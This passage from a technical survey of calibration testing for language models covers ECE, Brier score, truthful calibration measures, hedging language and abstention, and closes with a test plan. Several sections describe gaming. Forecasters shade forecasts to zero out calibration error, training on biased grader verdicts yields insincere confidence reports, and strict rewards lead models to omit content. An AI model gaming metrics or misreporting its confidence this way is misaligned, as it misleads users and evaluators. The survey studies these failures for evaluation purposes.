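| 56.7% on everything | 0 | 0.2456 | 0 | 0.2456 |
| 95%, 75%, 50% | 0.0383 | 0.2456 | 0.0822 | 0.2017 |

The overconfident model in the last row separates right answers from wrong ones as well as the honest model does, so rescaling its percentages correctly would recover everything it loses to overconfidence. Outcome variance depends on accuracy, so raw Brier scores are hard to compare between models that differ in accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time gets a Brier score of 0.0475 just by writing 95% every time.

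AUROC uses only the order of the confidences. It is 0.82 for both the honest and the overconfident model, and 0.5 for the constant one. This makes it a good guide to what a later correction could achieve, but a model that wrote 3%, 2% and 1% would also score 0.82. AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. In this example, the model's confidences separate the three kinds of question but not right from wrong answers within a kind, so its AUROC on medium questions alone would be 0.5. A high AUROC on a test that mixes school arithmetic with research problems may reflect only a difference in confidence between the two subjects.

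### Why honest reports can lose on ECE

The honest model's ECE is zero only if exactly 90, 60 and 20 answers out of each hundred are right. In a real test these counts vary by chance. If a tester draws 300 questions at random, with the three kinds equally likely, the expected ECE is about 0.032 for the honest reports and 0.023 for the constant 56.7%. The constant report scores better because all its answers fall into one group, where more wrong answers than expected on medium questions can be canceled by more right answers than expected on easy ones. The honest model's answers fall into three groups, and ECE counts the chance error in each.

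*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that replacing a model's varied reports with their average never raises the ECE, whatever the outcomes. It proves the same for the other calibration measures in use at the time. In its most extreme example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and no two are equal. Without bins, ECE compares each honest report with a single outcome, so an honest model's ECE is at least 1/3 however many questions there are. If the model always reports 50% instead, its ECE shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows.

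Binning avoids that extreme case but requires choosing the number of bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) explains that too few bins average away real errors, while too many make chance variation look like miscalibration. It proposes comparing answers whose confidences are next to each other in rank instead. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that changing only the number of bins can also reverse the ranking of two predictors.

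### Calibration measures that reward the truth

A calibration measure is truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error on a random sample. The Brier score has this property, but it stays well above zero for a perfectly calibrated model whose answers are uncertain. A measure of only calibration should also be complete and sound. It is complete if its error per question approaches zero for correct probabilities as the number of questions grows, and sound if that error does not approach zero for wrong probabilities.

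Hartline and colleagues meet all three requirements with the averaged two-bin error. One picks a boundary at random between 0 and 1 and puts the answers with lower reports in one bin and the rest in the other. In each bin one adds up report minus outcome and squares the total. The error is the sum of the two squares, divided by the square of the number of questions T and averaged over all boundaries. If the outcomes are independent, its expected value is

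(the same error with true probabilities in place of outcomes) + Σ p(1 − p) ÷ T²

The first term is zero when the model's reports are honest, and the second is the same whatever the model reports. Ordinary binned errors lack this property. They divide by the size of each bin, so a model can reduce the effect of chance by moving answers between bins.

On 300 randomly drawn questions from the running example, the expected error is about 0.0005 for the honest reports, 0.0008 for the constant and 0.024 for the overconfident model. The honest reports now have the lowest error, though only slightly lower than the constant's, because both are calibrated.

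The proof covers a fixed batch of questions with independent outcomes. If two questions depend on the same fact, so that the model gets both right or both wrong, their errors add up when they fall in the same bin. The model could then lower its expected error by stating slightly different confidence levels for the two, so that the bin boundary sometimes separates them.

Cheating is easier when the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) studies this sequential setting, assuming that the forecaster knows the true probability of each next outcome. In its example, every block of three outcomes consists of a fair coin flip, a certain 0 and a certain 1. An honest forecaster predicts 50%, 0% and 100%, and has some calibration error because the coin rarely lands on each side equally often. A strategic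 forecaster predicts 50% for the coin, and 50% again for whichever certain outcome is the opposite of the coin's result. Exactly half of the outcomes forecast at 50% are then 1s, so the ECE is zero even though one forecast in every block is dishonest.

To fix this, they score random subsets of the forecasts and average the results, so the forecaster can't be sure which past errors need cancelling. They score each subset with smooth calibration error, which changes only gradually as a forecast changes. They prove that honest forecasting then has at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable error, even when the outcomes depend on one another.

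Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) show in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no sound and complete measure can perfectly reward honest forecasting when forecasts are made in sequence, even if the outcomes are independent. Suppose 20 fair coin flips are followed by 20 certain 1s. About once in a million tries, every flip comes up 0. An honest forecaster then switches to 100% and is left with 20 failed forecasts at 50%, whereas one who keeps forecasting 50% looks perfectly calibrated, because half of the 40 outcomes are 1s. Their general proof also covers measures that take the order of events into account. But the advantage from lying can be tiny. They construct a measure under which honest forecasting has at most 1 + δ times the lowest possible error, where δ shrinks almost exponentially with the number of forecasts.

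A low error should also guarantee good decisions. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) calls a measure decision-theoretic if it limits how much anyone acting on the forecasts could lose compared with acting on the best constant forecast. It proves that, in the sequential setting, a complete decision-theoretic measure can't also be truthful, even approximately. The conflict arises because even a tiny change in a forecast flips a user's decision if it crosses their threshold.

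Random noise in the true probabilities largely removes the conflict, because the probabilities then rarely fall exactly on a threshold. Qiao and Zhao's own measure takes random subsets of the forecasts, finds the largest total error below any cut-off in each subset, and averages the results. This measure is truthful up to a slowly growing factor and a small added term when there is noise, and up to a constant factor when outcomes are independent, even without noise.

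Most language model tests are closer to the batch setting, since the model answers each question without seeing its earlier grades. The sequential results apply to models that forecast daily events or get feedback during a long task.

### Whether the wording matches the confidence

Users often don't see a model's confidence as a percentage. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that reports 70% confidence on 50 trivia questions, gets 35 right, and phrases every reply as plain fact. Its reported confidence is perfectly calibrated, but someone who reads only the replies gets no warning about the 15 errors.

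To test the words a model uses to express uncertainty, we have to turn them into numbers. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled 115 expressions of uncertainty from psychological studies, with an average of 336 human ratings each, and used these values to score the hedges that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote. The hedges separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, and worse than chance in the eighth, which tested GPT-4o on school arithmetic. The models also often wrote "possible" when they were considerably more certain than a human reader would assume.

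Duan and colleagues then fitted a new value for each phrase, based on how often the model was right when it used that phrase. Software can use these values, but a person who reads "possible" will still take it in the ordinary sense.

Fitted values also work only if the model uses each phrase consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more responses and counting how many did not contradict it. A phrase's average confidence on one part of a dataset predicted the confidence on the rest with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets, the error was 0.12 to 0.29.

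Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, Qwen3-32B's average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A table of phrase values fitted on medical questions may therefore be of little use on legal ones.

Researchers summarize the match between words and confidence with a faithfulness score, which *MetaFaith* (2025) defines as

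1 − average |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability conveyed by an answer's wording, usually as judged by another language model. Models are confident in most of their answers, so a common variant of the measure weights all confidence levels equally. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 on this variant.

Those scores are worse than they look, because a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. One that sounds half-sure about everything scores 0.75, since its wording is never more than 0.5 away from its confidence. Like ECE, the measure uses absolute distance and can reward a constant report. A tester should also check that the wording becomes more decisive as confidence rises.

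Scores at each level of confidence help test whether a trained model's uncertainty is honest. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports these scores for Llama 3.1 8B after training on factual questions. With one method of selecting training data, faithfulness was 0.91 when the model was over 90% confident but 0.62 when it was 20% to 30% confident.

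In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) found that training models to reason did not by itself improve the match between the confidence they express and their internal confidence. They compared the wording of each reasoning step with three estimates of internal confidence, based on hidden states, token probabilities and repeated sampling. Prompts that improve the match in ordinary models mostly did not help reasoning models.

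Fine-tuning can directly change how a model words its uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) samples a model's answers, adds hedges that match how often the answers agree, and trains the model on the result, aiming to leave the answers unchanged. The hedges can only be as good as the confidence signal they are based on. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own method, which rewrites replies.

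### ConfTuner as a worked case

Training on percentages may also improve the words a model uses. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, fine-tune a model to write its confidence after each answer. When the model is about to write the number, it has a probability qᵢ for each whole number i from 0 to 100. The loss is the Brier score it would get on average if it sampled the number from these probabilities:

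loss = Σ qᵢ × (outcome − i/100)²

This loss is a weighted average of ordinary Brier losses, so its expected value is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the answer's true chance of being right. For a chance of 0.667, that number is 67. The method only requires labeling each answer right or wrong, and doesn't need target confidences or repeated sampling.

ConfTuner calculates the average over all 101 numbers exactly, whereas reinforcement learning estimates it from samples. But a model that almost never writes low percentages will still learn slowly at first, as Qwen3-8B did under RLCR.

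Li and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA and tested them on that dataset and four others. The table gives ECE before and after training.

| Tested on | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.677 → 0.103 |
| TriviaQA | 0.190 → 0.039 | 0.430 → 0.355 | 0.372 → 0.174 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.190 → 0.128 | 0.131 → 0.130 | 0.293 → 0.213 |
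| StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) | 0.147 → 0.139 | 0.220 → 0.182 | 0.281 → 0.182 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.377 → 0.196 | 0.479 → 0.348 | 0.575 → 0.272 |

ECE fell in every case, but by very different amounts. Llama became almost perfectly calibrated on HotpotQA and on trivia, but its confidence was still off by about 20 points on questions designed to mislead people. Qwen remained badly calibrated even on the dataset it trained on. On StrategyQA, prompting Qwen three times and averaging its stated confidence gave a lower ECE (0.123) than training did. The honest number was guaranteed to minimize the loss for all three models, so that guarantee is of little use in predicting how close a particular model will get to it.

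Li and colleagues then asked the trained models to describe their confidence as high, medium or low, which they had not been trained to do. They scored the results with AUROC because these words have no agreed probabilities. ConfTuner did better than the other training methods, though slightly worse than it had with percentages, so the training affected more than the choice of digits. But the models were still asked for their confidence, and a model could answer that question well while writing everything else with full assurance.

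How a model is asked to answer can also affect how overconfident it appears. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it gave a numerical rating. A test using only numerical ratings would have greatly overstated how overconfident this model was in words.

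### Whether the model acts on its confidence

There is good evidence that a model's internal confidence can drive whether it abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured four models' confidence on multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. The earlier confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. In Gemma 3 27B, directly shifting the internal activity towards the pattern seen on high-confidence questions made the model abstain less, and shifting it the other way made it abstain more. When they told models to answer only above a given confidence, abstention changed with the threshold.

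This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that models keep answering as the penalty for errors rises. One difference is that Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold and had the model rate its confidence before deciding whether to answer, whereas a model given only a penalty has to work out the threshold itself. That may not fully explain the conflict, since Wang and colleagues also told models to use their confidence when deciding, and this hardly changed the models' behavior.

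In that experiment, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same as the penalty rose. Honest confidence should stay the same, because the stakes do not affect whether an answer is true. The higher penalty should have changed only whether the models chose to answer.

Wang and colleagues then used a simple program to choose between answering and abstaining by comparing each stated confidence with the threshold implied by the penalty. On very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.52 to −0.17. Abstaining on every question would have scored exactly zero, so most of the gain probably came from answering less, and the stated confidence was still too unreliable to identify answers worth giving.

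Even when a model acts in line with its stated confidence, both its actions and its confidence may track something other than whether its answers are correct. Kumaran extended the experiment described at the start to four reasoning models and found the same pattern. Across all eight models, stated confidence predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. In Gemma 4, a classifier that read the model's internal activity just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66.

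Abstaining when appropriate and stating accurate confidence may also be separate skills for a model. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) gave 14 models 3,000 questions they were unlikely to be able to answer. The questions concerned invented entities, events after the models' training, very obscure facts, or details missing from a supplied document. Models that abstained more often were not reliably better calibrated when they did answer, though 14 models are too few to rule out a link. A model that refused every question would get a perfect abstention score on such a test, so a tester also needs questions that the model can answer.

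### What the grader's verdict leaves out

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC all compare the model's reported confidence with a grader's verdict. None of them measures the model's credence, so a good result doesn't show that the reported confidence matches it.

Suppose an automatic grader rejects 10% of right answers, perhaps because of unusual wording, and accepts 5% of wrong ones. It will then accept an answer that has probability p of being right with probability 0.05 + 0.85p. In the running example, it accepts answers with a 90%, 60% and 20% chance of being right 81.5%, 56% and 22% of the time. A model that honestly and accurately reports 90%, 60% and 20% will therefore have an ECE of nearly 5 points under this grader. If a designer trains the model on the same grader's verdicts, it will learn to write 81.5%, 56% and 22%, and a test with that grader will show perfect calibration. If the model's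 credences have not changed, the training has made its reports insincere. The designer could expose the problem by rechecking a sample of verdicts by hand, but not by adding more questions.

A change in the type of question can also affect a model's calibration without affecting its sincerity. A model that writes its average accuracy on a topic beside every answer, as in the earlier example, is calibrated only while the questions stay equally hard. If they became easier, it would look underconfident even though its behavior hadn't changed.

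In the reverse case, a model's wording matches its confidence, but its confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Gani and colleagues' results for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on very hard expert questions appear to fit this pattern. The model's wording conveyed an average confidence of 0.68, close to the 0.65 they measured by repeated sampling, but only 6% of its final answers were right. The comparison is loose because the confidence figures describe steps of reasoning, and a solution can have many sound steps but still end in a wrong answer.

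Testing sincerity directly requires a measure of credence, and the available measures give different results. For another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on the same questions, average internal confidence was 0.82 when measured from hidden states, 0.61 from token probabilities and 0.70 from sampling. Kumaran treated letter probabilities as the best evidence of what simpler models believed, but in four of seven comparisons on reasoning models, these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones less well than stated confidence did.

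A tester can partly overcome this difficulty by checking what changes the model's stated confidence. Adding a helpful document to the prompt should raise both the stated confidence and the agreement between samples. Raising the stakes, or telling the model that its user dislikes hedging, should change neither. If the model's percentages follow the user's tastes, it is clearly not reporting its credence. A model that passes these tests could still misreport its credence in some consistent way.

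### A short test plan

1. **Data.** Set aside at least 1,000 questions that played no part in training, including some the model can't answer. Recheck a few hundred of the grader's verdicts by hand, choosing from both accepted and rejected answers. If several questions share a source, keep them together when resampling to estimate the margin of error.

2. **Measures.** Report the Brier score with its three terms, and AUROC both overall and within each subject. To judge calibration alone, use the averaged two-bin error, or work out how much ECE chance would produce. One can do this by treating the model's stated probabilities as true, simulating right and wrong answers from them a few hundred times, and calculating the ECE each time. If the real ECE is typical of the simulated ones, the test has found no miscalibration.

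3. **Thresholds.** Ask the model to answer only when it is at least 50%, 75% or 90% sure, and score its decisions with the matching error penalties of 1, 3 and 9. Compare them with three alternatives: applying the threshold to its stated confidence from outside, answering everything, and abstaining on everything. If the outside threshold does better than the model's own decisions, deploy it that way. Also check that the stated percentages stay the same when only the penalty changes.

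4. **New domains.** Test at least two subjects and one question format that were absent from training, and report each separately. Any correction to the percentages should come from familiar questions only, since the purpose is to learn what happens where nobody has fitted one. For each domain, compare the Brier score with that of a constant report equal to the model's accuracy there.

5. **Wording.** Ask some of the questions without mentioning confidence. Have people read the replies and estimate how sure each one sounds, then compare their estimates with the confidence the model states when asked. Look at low-confidence answers separately, because there are usually few of them.

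6. **Free-form text.** Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it an open problem how to define confidence and correctness for open-ended writing, so begin with long tasks whose parts have known answers. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) uses such tasks and finds that the ECE of token probabilities rises from about 0.2 near the beginning of a response to more than 0.5 near the end, so record the position of each claim. Record how much of the necessary information the response covers, too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, found that strict rewards for well-supported claims also taught models to leave things out, and a model can lower its error rate in this way without becoming any more honest about its doubts.
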